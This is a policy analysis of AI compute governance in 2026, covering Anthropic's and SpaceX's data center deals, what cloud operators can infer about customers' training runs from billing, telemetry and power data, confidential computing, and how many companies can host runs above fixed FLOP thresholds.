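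Anthropic is doing very little of this building with its own money. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). The chips and buildings will mostly be on other companies' balance sheets, so ownership data alone would make Anthropic look much less integrated than it will be.

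It is unclear exactly who will do what at these sites, partly because "operating" a data center can mean either keeping the building powered and cool or running the chips. Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, a company that will develop and operate sites and lease them to Anthropic. Macquarie's funds will own it together with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. But in June, Austin Globe's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* relayed a report in The Information that Anthropic planned to operate its leased data centers itself. Both can be true if Theseus looks after the building and Anthropic runs the chips.

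In that case, the landlord would know how much power Anthropic used, and the company leasing it the chips would know how many chips Anthropic had. Neither would know how long any job ran or how many chips it used. Anthropic's cloud providers can usually work out at least part of this today.

This could affect a large part of Anthropic's compute. UA.News reports that Anthropic's payments under its five-year leases for Anthropic Direct total $125.2 billion, or about $25 billion a year. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud, roughly $114.5 billion with Google's and almost $45 billion with Microsoft's over seven to ten years. Those three contracts total $27 billion to $38 billion a year. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX and several neoclouds, but it wants sites like River Bend to replace the most expensive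 rented capacity. By the end of the decade, its own sites could therefore provide nearly as much of its compute as the three hyperscalers combined.

The hyperscalers were never fully independent of Anthropic. Amazon and Google are among its largest shareholders, and Google has committed up to $40 billion to it. If either company stopped supplying Anthropic with compute, it would lose those sales and reduce the value of its own stake.

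Anthropic may be reducing its reliance on electricity companies too. According to CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*, it bought commitments for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not verify this. If a lab generates its own power, an inspector can't check the lab's logs against an electricity bill, but a gas bill would be a reasonable substitute.

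### SpaceX as a supplier to its rivals

Until 2026, xAI was the clearest example of a lab that supplied its own compute. Epoch AI describes it as the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the compute it used. After xAI merged with SpaceX, SpaceX took over the Colossus data centers in Memphis and soon began renting them out.

In May 2026, Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts of power. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* suggests that the site's mix of chip types made it poorly suited to training Grok, SpaceX's model. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar explanation from Bloomberg, which also found that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to its other data centers. Anthropic said it would use the chips mainly to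 serve Claude customers.

Anthropic added capacity at the newer Colossus 2 later that month. The price was $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or about $45 billion in total, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). By October, further agreements had raised the possible total to $120.5 billion. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* says the payments could reach about $3.1 billion a month from December.

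Google agreed in June to rent chips from SpaceX, although it owns more AI compute than any other company. It is to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, about $30 billion in all. *SpaceX*, an analysis in the newsletter Robonomics, puts the number of chips at 110,000. It estimates that Google and Anthropic together had rented about 205,000 of the 550,000 chips then at Colossus 2. By that estimate, and counting all of Colossus 1 as rented, SpaceX was renting out about 55% of the chips at the two sites by the middle of the year. The share has probably risen since, because Anthropic's contracts have grown so much.

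SpaceX now has about as much computing capacity as the biggest neocloud. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* reports that it had 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, up from 0.6 gigawatts a year earlier. CoreWeave reported slightly more for the same date. SpaceX's AI division took in $7.6 billion in the third quarter. Sriram's (2026) *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* reports that most of this came from renting out compute. Its customers include Anthropic, Google and the developer Reflection AI.

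Anthropic's rental of capacity at Colossus 1 is partly good for monitoring. When xAI used the site itself, no outside company had records of what xAI did there. SpaceX now knows how much of the site Anthropic is renting, and it has no obvious reason to cover up a competitor's misconduct.

SpaceX's and Anthropic's accounts provide a rough check on each other. According to SpaceX's filing, an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5.0 billion. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος puts Anthropic's computing costs for the quarter at $9.9 billion, with about half going on expensive rented capacity such as SpaceX's, which is consistent with the filing. Nobody can make the same comparison for the compute SpaceX uses to train Grok, because SpaceX doesn't pay anyone else for that compute.

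However, SpaceX has conflicting interests as an enforcer because Anthropic is both its customer and its rival. It might ignore a real problem because it would lose a third of its revenue if it cut Anthropic off, or it could exaggerate a small problem to slow a competitor down. A regulator could reduce both risks by setting a fixed threshold for reports and deciding itself how to respond to them. Anthropic might also reasonably object to SpaceX inspecting its work closely.

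The contract would also be a slow means of enforcement. Its May version let either company end it on 90 days' notice, which is as long as the whole training run in Heim and colleagues' example of how a developer might reach 10^26 operations. A regulator that wanted SpaceX to stop a dangerous run would need the contract or the law to allow a much faster shutdown.

Colossus 2 is also harder to monitor because SpaceX uses the site for its own work as well as its customers'. SpaceX said in its prospectus in May that it was training Grok 5 there while also selling capacity to Anthropic. An outside observer tracking the building's power use could not tell which company caused an increase. Only SpaceX could, and it could give an independent account of its customers' use but not of its own.

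The division between the two could also change quickly. Business Today reports that Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google can do the same from 2027, though Elon Musk claims Google wants more capacity. If either left, SpaceX could use the chips for Grok within months, and the chips would again have no outside record keeper. A regulator would therefore need updates at least every quarter on who was using each large block of chips, because a one-time register of data centers and their owners would soon be out of date.

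#### Whether Meta and OpenAI will follow

The evidence that other labs are becoming cloud providers is much weaker. For Meta, it consists mainly of SemiAnalysis's forecast of a deal with Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in November 2025 that the company was looking at ways to sell computing capacity directly to others, but OpenAI has since had trouble getting enough compute for itself.

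OpenAI would also differ from SpaceX as a seller because it rents most of its chips, so it would be reselling capacity that Oracle or another company runs. This would put another company between the operator of a cluster and its final customer, and of the companies involved, only OpenAI would know who that customer was.

### How visible the sites are

One advantage of self-built data centers for a regulator is that the largest are almost impossible to hide. About 1,300 people are working around the clock at River Bend, on land used for timber and hunting a year earlier. Large sites need permits and power connections, satellites can photograph them, and neighbors notice them. Tom's Hardware reports that local opposition blocked 45 American data center projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

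The owners are also few and well known. The European Union's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI already place duties on large developers, whoever owns their chips. The regulatory office that asks a lab about its models could also ask about its clusters. This is more practical than supervising a few dozen neoclouds and relying on one of them to notice a problem.

Labs are also looking for smaller sites. In September 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were exploring deals for existing data centers of 20 to 30 megawatts, including some in the Nordic countries. These would be much harder to spot because the buildings already exist. The labs want them mainly for inference, which they can spread over many places. But even a 30-megawatt site could hold around 30,000 H100-equivalents, at CoreWeave's ratio of about a million per gigawatt. Under Heim and colleagues' assumptions,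 that would be enough to perform 10^26 operations in about six months.

Securities law has given outsiders another way to learn about labs' compute. SpaceX and Anthropic both disclosed a good deal when they prepared to sell shares, and investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculated from the company's accounts that at least 66% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. That is more than the public knew about any leading lab's spending in 2023. But the filing doesn't give Anthropic's capacity in gigawatts or explain how the company divides its chips between training and serving customers. OpenAI had filed only confidentially, so its accounts were not yet public.

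Anthropic manages all its compute as one shared pool, and its own software distributes work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Each supplier has records of its own part, but only Anthropic can see the whole. Requiring labs to keep and report records of their total compute use would therefore be useful even if they went back to renting every chip. A regulator could then use the suppliers' bills to help check a lab's report, but the bills can confirm less of it as the lab runs more chips itself.

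## What an operator can see of its customers' work

A cloud company can work out fairly well how much compute a customer had, and it can probably tell whether the customer was training a large model. It usually can't tell what data went into the model or what the finished model can do, because it doesn't look at customers' code. How much the company can see also depends on what it rents out, and the largest AI customers tend to rent in ways that let their provider see little.

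### From the invoice to the code

Heim and colleagues found that cloud providers typically hold their customers' names, identity documents, bank details, tax numbers and the IP addresses they log in from. Customers can fake much of this. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers check the few customers who rent computing power at frontier scale as strictly as banks check risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on who really owns the company.

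A provider has its own record of which chips each customer reserved and for how long, and the customer can hardly falsify it. Providers also often meter the data going in and out of a cluster, and they know which servers have links fast enough to work together on one job.

Providers normally monitor power draw and the traffic between servers to keep their equipment working properly. They also have a commercial reason to watch power closely. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training left only about 3% power headroom, because all the chips reached their peak together, while inference left about 21%. Some providers also record how busy each chip is and how fast data moves through its memory. Whether they can do this without the customer's help depends on who controls the software on the server.

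Providers normally look at a customer's code, training data and job settings only with the customer's consent, or when this is necessary to keep the cluster working or comply with the law.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means estimating how much compute a customer used, whatever the work was. The simplest version is the chip-hour calculation that Egan and Heim proposed. Suppose a customer rents 8,000 H100s for 30 days. Nvidia rates the chip at about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the total is

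8,000 chips × 2.59 million seconds × 9.9 × 10^14 × utilization ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP × utilization

The customer used about 7 × 10^24 FLOP if utilization was 34%, and slightly more than 10^25 if it was 50%. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models above 10^25 FLOP. The provider has to measure or guess the utilization to tell whether the customer crossed that threshold.

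The provider can calculate an upper limit on the number of operations without measuring anything. If the chips ran at full speed all month, they did 2.1 × 10^25 operations. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which developers can also use for training, so a safe limit would be about 4 × 10^25. Such a limit is too loose to settle a close case, but it is very good for ruling customers out. A customer who rented 100 H100s for the same month can't have done more than about 5 × 10^23 operations, so the provider doesn't need to look further.

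A provider can narrow the estimate using counters that record how many instructions its AI chips execute, and the rate at which data moves through the chips' memory. Even an exact count would not give the size of one training run, because the same 8,000 chips could have trained one model, run dozens of small experiments or answered users' questions all month. Heim and colleagues also recommended recording how fast a customer uses compute, not just the total, because part of a training run may have taken place on another company's chips.

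Electricity looks like a convenient independent check. In principle,

operations = (energy used − overhead) ÷ energy per operation

where the overhead includes cooling and the power that idle chips draw. The trouble is the energy per operation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a calculation of this kind but warns that a chip's efficiency has a complex relationship with its power draw. It depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, among other things, and a power meter shows none of these.

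*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared work a power meter could miss, using measurements on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. It assumes a perfect meter and an operator that has declared some of its work. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out undeclared work equal to 116% of everything the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the undeclared work might use a faster format. It fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions considered, when a verifier could also rerun the declared work under the same conditions.

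Comparing a lab's own log with its electricity use is therefore a weaker check than it seems. The number of chips and the hours they were available give a firmer limit on how much computing the lab could have done, as long as someone independent has counted the chips.

### Telling training from inference

Workload classification means inferring the type of job from its pattern of use. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with heavy, regular traffic between servers and little traffic to the internet. Inference involves constant exchanges with users and tends to rise and fall with demand.

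Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that providers could probably recognize both at large scale, but the evidence was limited. Their strongest evidence was a set of classifiers, trained on data from an MIT computing cluster, that distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Researchers had mostly generated such data by running the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. A 5% error rate could also be too high if every mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

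Three experiments from 2026 give much better evidence. They take measurements from the server's software, a chip's power cables and a whole building's meter.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier to detect whether a chip was training a model. It used nine readings that Nvidia chips report routinely, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, taken once a second. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of chip, of which 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video processing. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Given half a minute of readings, it was right 98.2% of the time. On ordinary jobs from a type of chip missing from its training data, it was right more than 99% of the time.

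The classifier mistook 3.06% of the non-training work for training. That error rate is low for an experiment, but it would produce many false alarms in commercial use. A customer that runs only inference for 30 days produces 86,400 half-minute samples, and at that rate the classifier would wrongly flag about 2,600 of them. A provider would have to combine many samples before acting. Combining them would help a lot if the errors were random, but very little if the classifier kept misjudging the same unusual customer.

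None of Rahman and Tajdari's jobs used more than eight chips, a tiny fraction of a frontier cluster. Monitoring may well be easier at the larger scale, because chips that train a model together exchange data in recognizable patterns. But the method works only if the readings are genuine, and an operator that controls the server's software can fake them. This is a serious problem when a regulator monitors a lab that runs its own chips, though it matters little when a cloud company monitors its own equipment.

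A sensor that the operator doesn't control avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen. It could distinguish training mainly because the short step in which the chip updates the model's weights has a distinctive electrical pattern. But the result comes from a single chip, and somebody would have to install and guard such probes.

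Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tried to do the same in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, using power-meter readings for a whole facility, which are roughly what a landlord would have. When many chips train one model, they alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, and their power draw drops by around 30% during the exchange. The researchers used this rhythm to identify training. On simulated data, they detected at least 96% of ordinary training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of the samples that contained no training run.

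In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study gave a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues have since reported one, but only for simulated power data. They had to build the inference part of the simulation themselves and have not checked it against a real data center. The method needs at least two readings a second, but billing meters usually average over minutes. Other repetitive work can cause false positives, possibly including some kinds of large-scale inference. In the simulation, one job accounted for 90% of the peak computing power, so a building with several large tenants would probably need a meter for each.

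All three teams also tested training jobs disguised as something else, which sometimes escaped detection but usually made the training slower or less efficient.

Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces large numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the training consists of inference. None of the three experiments includes results for a large run of this kind. A classifier might label only the learning stage as training and so underestimate the whole run's compute.

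Even with better classifiers, a provider would still need access to a developer's code and data to confirm, for example, that the developer had run a particular safety evaluation. Without that access, a model trained on dangerous biological data could look almost identical to a harmless one of the same size.

Classification is probably most useful for checking what customers say about themselves. Heim and colleagues suggested that the provider follow up whenever the classification contradicts the customer's account or is uncertain. A misclassification would then usually lead to a phone call rather than an accusation.

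### How the form of rental changes the view

How much a provider sees depends on how much of the software it runs. In a managed service, the customer submits a job and the provider runs nearly everything else. With a virtual machine, the customer gets what looks like its own computer, while the provider runs the underlying software that shares out the physical machine. In a bare-metal rental, the customer rents whole servers and installs and runs the software itself. A single tenant can also lease an entire cluster and decide which jobs run where. A provider that acts only as a landlord runs none of the software.

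The table below infers what each form leaves visible from who controls the equipment and software. Individual contracts may allow more or less.

| What the company provides | Whose identity it knows | Chips and hours | Power and network traffic | Activity inside the chips | Code and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The customer's | For each job | Yes | Yes | Within reach, but the contract limits access |
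| Virtual machine | The customer's | For each machine | Yes | Partly | With consent or a legal order |
| Bare-metal servers | The customer's | For each server | Yes | Mostly with consent | With the customer's help |
| Whole cluster for one tenant | The tenant's | Only the total | Total power, and internal traffic if the provider runs the network | With consent | With the tenant's help |
| Building only | The tenant's, which may not be the user | Only if the tenant discloses them | Power for the site or for each tenant | No | No |

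A provider sees much less detail about a customer's work on bare metal than on virtual machines. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the operating system beneath them. A bare-metal customer controls both and could switch off the provider's readings. The provider would still have the separate management hardware found in most servers, which can report power and temperature. Even a virtual machine often has direct control of whole AI chips, and the provider may then need the customer to run a monitoring program.

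Nobody seems to have published figures on how much AI compute customers rent in each form. Neoclouds offer several forms, but their largest known contracts, such as Lambda's with Anthropic, are for whole clusters. These probably account for most of the compute neoclouds supply to labs. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 also covers the entire site. Labs that train on their own chips use none of these forms.

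National clusters vary more in how much their operators can see. On public machines such as JUPITER and Isambard-AI, the operator can see about as much as a managed-service provider can. At the Saudi campus at Oxagon, DataVolt would see about as much of what happens on Nebius's chips as a landlord would.

Providers therefore often see the least detail about the largest AI workloads. This matters most if the tenant is an unfamiliar company, since the provider could report who it was and how many chips it had, but perhaps nothing about how it used them.

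An operator can't reliably judge a customer's work by the size of individual jobs either, because a tenant with a whole cluster can split up its work as easily as a lab with its own chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates job size low on feasibility as a way to check treaties.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing would use hardware to keep a provider from reading its customers' code and data. Normally, somebody with enough control over a server can read a model's weights or its users' questions from memory, even if the contract forbids it. With confidential computing, the job runs in a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates and encrypts with keys the provider never holds. A court order to the provider would then produce only encrypted data, and the authorities would have to seek the readable data from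 the customer.

Confidential mode also hides some of the information useful for classification. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. The tools that trace a program's activity on the chips turn off in confidential mode because such detail could leak secrets. But the chips used about as much energy as in normal mode, or slightly less. Detecting training from power draw would therefore probably still work, though none of the three experiments reports trying it on encrypted jobs.

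The customer also cannot hide how many chips it has. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) explains that on Nvidia's newer B300 servers, the provider still starts the virtual machines, assigns chips to them and manages the connections between chips. Compute accounting from billing records would therefore still work.

Slower computation has been one reason not to encrypt large training runs. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai and so have an interest in good results, measured a slowdown of only 1% to 3% for well-configured inference, but 10% to 13% for training on eight chips. Encrypting the traffic between the chips caused nearly all of the training slowdown. They did not measure training across several servers, so the slowdown for a frontier run is unknown. Some cloud services have also offered confidential computing only on a small scale. Google Cloud's version for the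 H100 required a machine with a single chip, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). For now, confidential computing is a bigger obstacle to seeing what customers do with finished models than to seeing frontier training.

The same technology could let customers prove things that providers can't check today. The hardware can sign a statement of which software it loaded, a process called attestation. If a regulator and a developer agreed on a program that runs a safety evaluation, the developer could run it in a trusted execution environment and hand over the signed result without revealing the model's weights. Heim and colleagues thought developers might also prove in this way that they hadn't trained on a particular dataset, but nobody had fully tested such methods in commercial use when they wrote.

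Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that the software does what its makers claim, so somebody the regulator trusts has to inspect the program first. A proof about one job also doesn't show what the developer did with its other chips. Covering every chip might require monitoring built into the hardware.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that takes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all traffic entering or leaving a data center and records the time. If a verifier later had doubts, the operator would have to show that its declared jobs matched the recorded traffic. The device is only a schematic design so far, and it could not monitor a data center that the operator had never declared.

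### The privacy objection

A provider's records can reveal things that customers would rather keep private, even without any code or data. Heim and colleagues report that the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the US president, criticized an American plan for cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer. The committee argued that the plan would intrude on privacy, do little against cyberattacks and make American cloud companies less competitive.

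One reply is that the high threshold limits oversight to very few customers. The other main reply is that coarse records are enough, most of which providers already hold. Rahman and Tajdari add that their nine readings contain no weights, training data or settings.

That reply is convincing for billing totals but less so for detailed measurements. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that some technical records could expose details of a customer's data. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers used physical signals from computer hardware to work out a model's architecture and reconstruct users' text. Readings taken once a second carry far less information than those from a probe that takes ten million a second, but a competitor could still use them to tell when a lab had started a large training run.

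A sensible compromise would be for the provider to run the classifier itself, keep only a summary such as the customer's name, the type of job and the estimated FLOP, and delete the raw readings after a fixed period. But investigators who suspected a mistake years later could not run the analysis again with a better classifier. Keeping the readings longer would make them more useful to investigators, but a thief or a curious employee could also learn more from them.

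## How many operators could host a large training run

At the end of 2025, at least ten companies owned enough AI chips to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, up from about seven at the end of 2023. The real number was probably closer to 20, because public data don't name many of the smaller owners. The count grew even though the hyperscalers' share also rose, because chips got faster and clusters got larger while the threshold stayed fixed. If the threshold had risen with the size of the largest training run, the count would have stayed at about seven.

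### The number of chips a run needs

The chip-hour formula that Egan and Heim proposed for measuring a customer's usage also works backwards. A chip with a peak speed of *P* FLOP per second, running for *t* seconds at utilization *u*, performs P × u × t FLOP. A run of *C* FLOP therefore needs this many chips:

N = C ÷ (P × u × t)

Nvidia's H100 peaks at about 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, half the 8-bit rating that Epoch AI uses to define an H100-equivalent. With 40% utilization and 90 days (7.78 million seconds), a run of 10^26 FLOP needs

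10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 32,500 H100s

A run of 10^25 FLOP needs a tenth of that, or about 3,250.

The 40% and the 90 days are assumptions. A developer that trained for 180 days would need half as many chips, and one that trained in 8-bit arithmetic could also use far fewer. Heim and colleagues estimated 60,000 H100s for the larger run, nearly twice the estimate here, so the lower figure makes it easier for an operator to qualify.

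The table repeats the calculation for the chips in Nvidia's GB200 servers, which are one generation newer than the H100. Epoch AI estimates that 100,000 of them can perform 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The power figures cover the servers but not the cooling. They are based on Epoch AI's estimates of 1,472 watts for each H100 and 2,080 watts for each newer chip. The rental cost uses the hourly prices Epoch AI assumed for 2025, which were $2 for an H100 and $3 for a newer chip.

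| Chip | Chips for 10^26 FLOP | Chips for 10^25 FLOP | Server power for 10^26 | Rental cost for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 32,500 | 3,250 | 48 MW | $140 million |
| GB200 | 12,900 | 1,290 | 27 MW | $83 million |

One new generation thus cut the number of chips needed by 60% and the power by more than 40%. The smaller run would need GB200 servers drawing less than 3 megawatts, which would cost about $8 million to rent. Rents have risen since 2025, but many companies could still afford that. Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which Anthropic plans to use in West Virginia, will lower these requirements again.

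### Why a fixed threshold covers more operators each year

Suppose the world has *K* H100-equivalents of AI compute. A company with a share *s* of it has s × K, which is enough to host the run if

s ≥ N ÷ K

The share of the world's compute that a company needs to host a large training run shrinks as the total stock grows. At the end of 2023, when the stock was about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a company needed 1.9% of it to host a run of 10^26 FLOP. Two years later, the stock was about 20 million and the company needed only 0.16%. Any company whose share stayed constant between those two figures became able to host such a run. If the stock triples again in 2026, as Epoch expects, 0.05% will be enough.

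An operator's share of computing power can fall even as it becomes able to host a large training run. Epoch AI found that the computing power of public-sector clusters grew 1.8-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold. Yet Isambard-AI, a public cluster in Bristol with 5,448 chips, is now large enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

The chips also have to work together, and clusters of that size are recent. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* lists more than 500 large installations, but none above 60,000 H100-equivalents was running before September 2024. That month xAI started its first 100,000 H100s in Memphis, and Meta and Microsoft seem to have had clusters of the same size by the end of October. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months. A later Epoch analysis,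 *Largest AI Data Center*, puts the doubling time for the largest site at seven months.

### Counting the companies

The best evidence for the end of 2023 is the research firm Omdia's estimate of H100 purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* reports that Meta and Microsoft had bought up to 150,000 each, and Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent 50,000 each. (Tencent's were presumably H800s, the version Nvidia made for China, because the United States had already barred sales of the H100 there.) The figures may cover one quarter or the whole year, but all six companies exceed 32,500 either way. CoreWeave is the seventh, since Epoch AI estimates that it added about 44,000 H100s in 2023.

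By the end of 2025, the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave were far above the threshold. xAI and Tesla brought the count to eight. xAI, which had no large cluster of its own in 2023, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents, and Tesla had disclosed 120,000 in September.

The other two are Tencent and ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft bought twice as many Nvidia Hopper GPUs as other big tech* reports Omdia's estimate that each ordered about 230,000 chips of the H100's generation in 2024. Most must have been weaker versions for the Chinese market, since Epoch puts all of China's official Nvidia purchases since 2022 at only 400,000 H100-equivalents. But even if all 230,000 were H20s, which have about 15% of an H100's speed, they would equal about 34,000 H100s. Those orders alone put ByteDance just over the threshold, and Tencent has its 2023 chips as well.

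| Threshold | H100-equivalents needed | Named owners above it, end of 2023 | Named owners above it, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 7 | 15 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 7 | 10 |

How many companies qualify for the larger run depends a good deal on how many chips it needs. At Heim and colleagues' figure of 60,000, only Meta and Microsoft would have qualified in 2023 on their H100 purchases alone. In 2025, all the companies except ByteDance would still have clearly qualified.

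The counts for the smaller run are much too low at both dates, because the sources mostly name large buyers. The five extra names for 2025 are EuroHPC (for its JUPITER supercomputer), the University of Bristol and three smaller companies. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reprints part of Epoch's cluster list, lists 10,000 H100s for the AI developer Imbue, 8,192 for the French company Sesterce and 8,000 for Nebius, but doesn't give the clusters' start dates. An ordinary GPU cloud can now easily host a run of 10^25 FLOP.

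#### How many the count could be missing

Epoch AI's totals imply that at most about 140 owners could have been above the 10^26 line at the end of 2025. About 4.4 million H100-equivalents then belonged either to Chinese companies, which Epoch AI counts as a group, or to owners it doesn't break down. If each of these owners had exactly 32,500, there would be about 135 of them, and adding the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI brings the total to about 140. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 24 for the end of 2023, assuming the hyperscalers' share was 63%, which is Epoch AI's estimate for early 2024.

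The true number must be far below 140 because companies differ enormously in size. If CoreWeave was still larger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined at the end of 2025, those 15 averaged fewer than 57,000 H100-equivalents, and perhaps five or six of them exceeded the threshold. A reasonable guess is 15 to 25 owners in total, including a few Chinese cloud companies and some large private buyers.

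By mid-2025, Epoch AI had also recorded plans for clusters above the 10^26 line by at least seven operators outside the ten: Fluidstack, Humain, Nebius, Nscale, Sesterce, Together AI and the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries. Some of these clusters may now be running, and others may never open. Epoch AI has since stopped updating the list. It covered an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's cluster performance in March 2025, and its Chinese systems are anonymous. Epoch AI's newer data on individual sites covers about 26% of world capacity, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, and focuses on finding the largest sites.

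Europe's planned public clusters show how sensitive the count of operators is to the 90-day limit. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) describes a planned network of 19 AI Factories with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each. Each could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP within 90 days but not one of 10^26, though a full-sized one would need less than an extra month for the larger run.

An operator may also own enough chips for a run without being able to host one. Tesla's chips may be spread over several sites, and CoreWeave has promised most of its fleet to customers. Google, by contrast, has 5 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 150 such runs at once, so the number of operators is a poor guide to how many runs there could be.

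### A threshold that moves with the frontier

The alternative is to define a large run relative to the largest one so far. The record at the end of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, which *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Matching it in 90 days would have taken about 16,000 H100s. If the largest runs grew four- to fivefold a year, as Epoch estimates, matching the record at the end of 2025 in the same time would have taken 260,000 to 400,000 H100s.

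Seven owners clearly had that many: the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI. A Chinese company might have too, but only if it held at least a quarter of all the AI compute that Chinese companies owned. At the end of 2023, when the threshold was much lower, seven named companies also met it, with Tencent in place of xAI. Several unnamed companies may have met it as well.

Kumar and Manning make the same comparison for models. They project how much compute the world will use for AI, assume that 30% to 40% of it goes into training models for release, and divide that among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts.

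| Models | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total so far | 23 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total so far | 0 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, released that year | 31 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The fixed thresholds cover more models every year, while the moving threshold covers about the same number each year from 2025. The estimates are very uncertain, with 90% ranges of 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 6 to 35 models a year for the moving threshold.

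The ranges from Kumar and Manning's method contained the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted the method to data from those same years, so this is weaker support than a test on other years would provide. Their medians are probably too low because the database they used includes only notable models. The number of operators won't grow in proportion to the number of models, because one company can train several.

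A moving threshold suits a regulator with a fixed staff. It leaves out Tesla, Tencent and ByteDance, every smaller neocloud and every public cluster in Europe. Those operators can't train the most capable model of the day, so they matter little if the main danger comes from systems nobody has built before.

Training runs below the frontier matter a lot if the danger is a specific ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. At the end of 2023, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have been larger than any before it. Two years later it was probably about a tenth the size of the largest, so a threshold set at the frontier would not have covered it. Better training methods make this worse, because each year developers can reach the same ability with less compute. They also weaken a fixed threshold, because a dangerous ability that once took well over 10^26 FLOP may eventually take less.

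It is still unclear which risks depend on absolute compute and which depend on distance from the frontier, but regulators can set thresholds before settling this. A light duty, such as keeping records of who rented the chips, could apply above a fixed threshold, and more burdensome duties could apply above one that moves with the frontier. Kumar and Manning similarly suggest that governments could reduce the burden on less risky models while adding staff to deal with the growing number of models.

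### Compute that a single-run threshold misses

Both kinds of threshold measure one training run, but most of a lab's compute goes to other things. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. If that was also true in 2025, final training runs used less than a quarter of the total.

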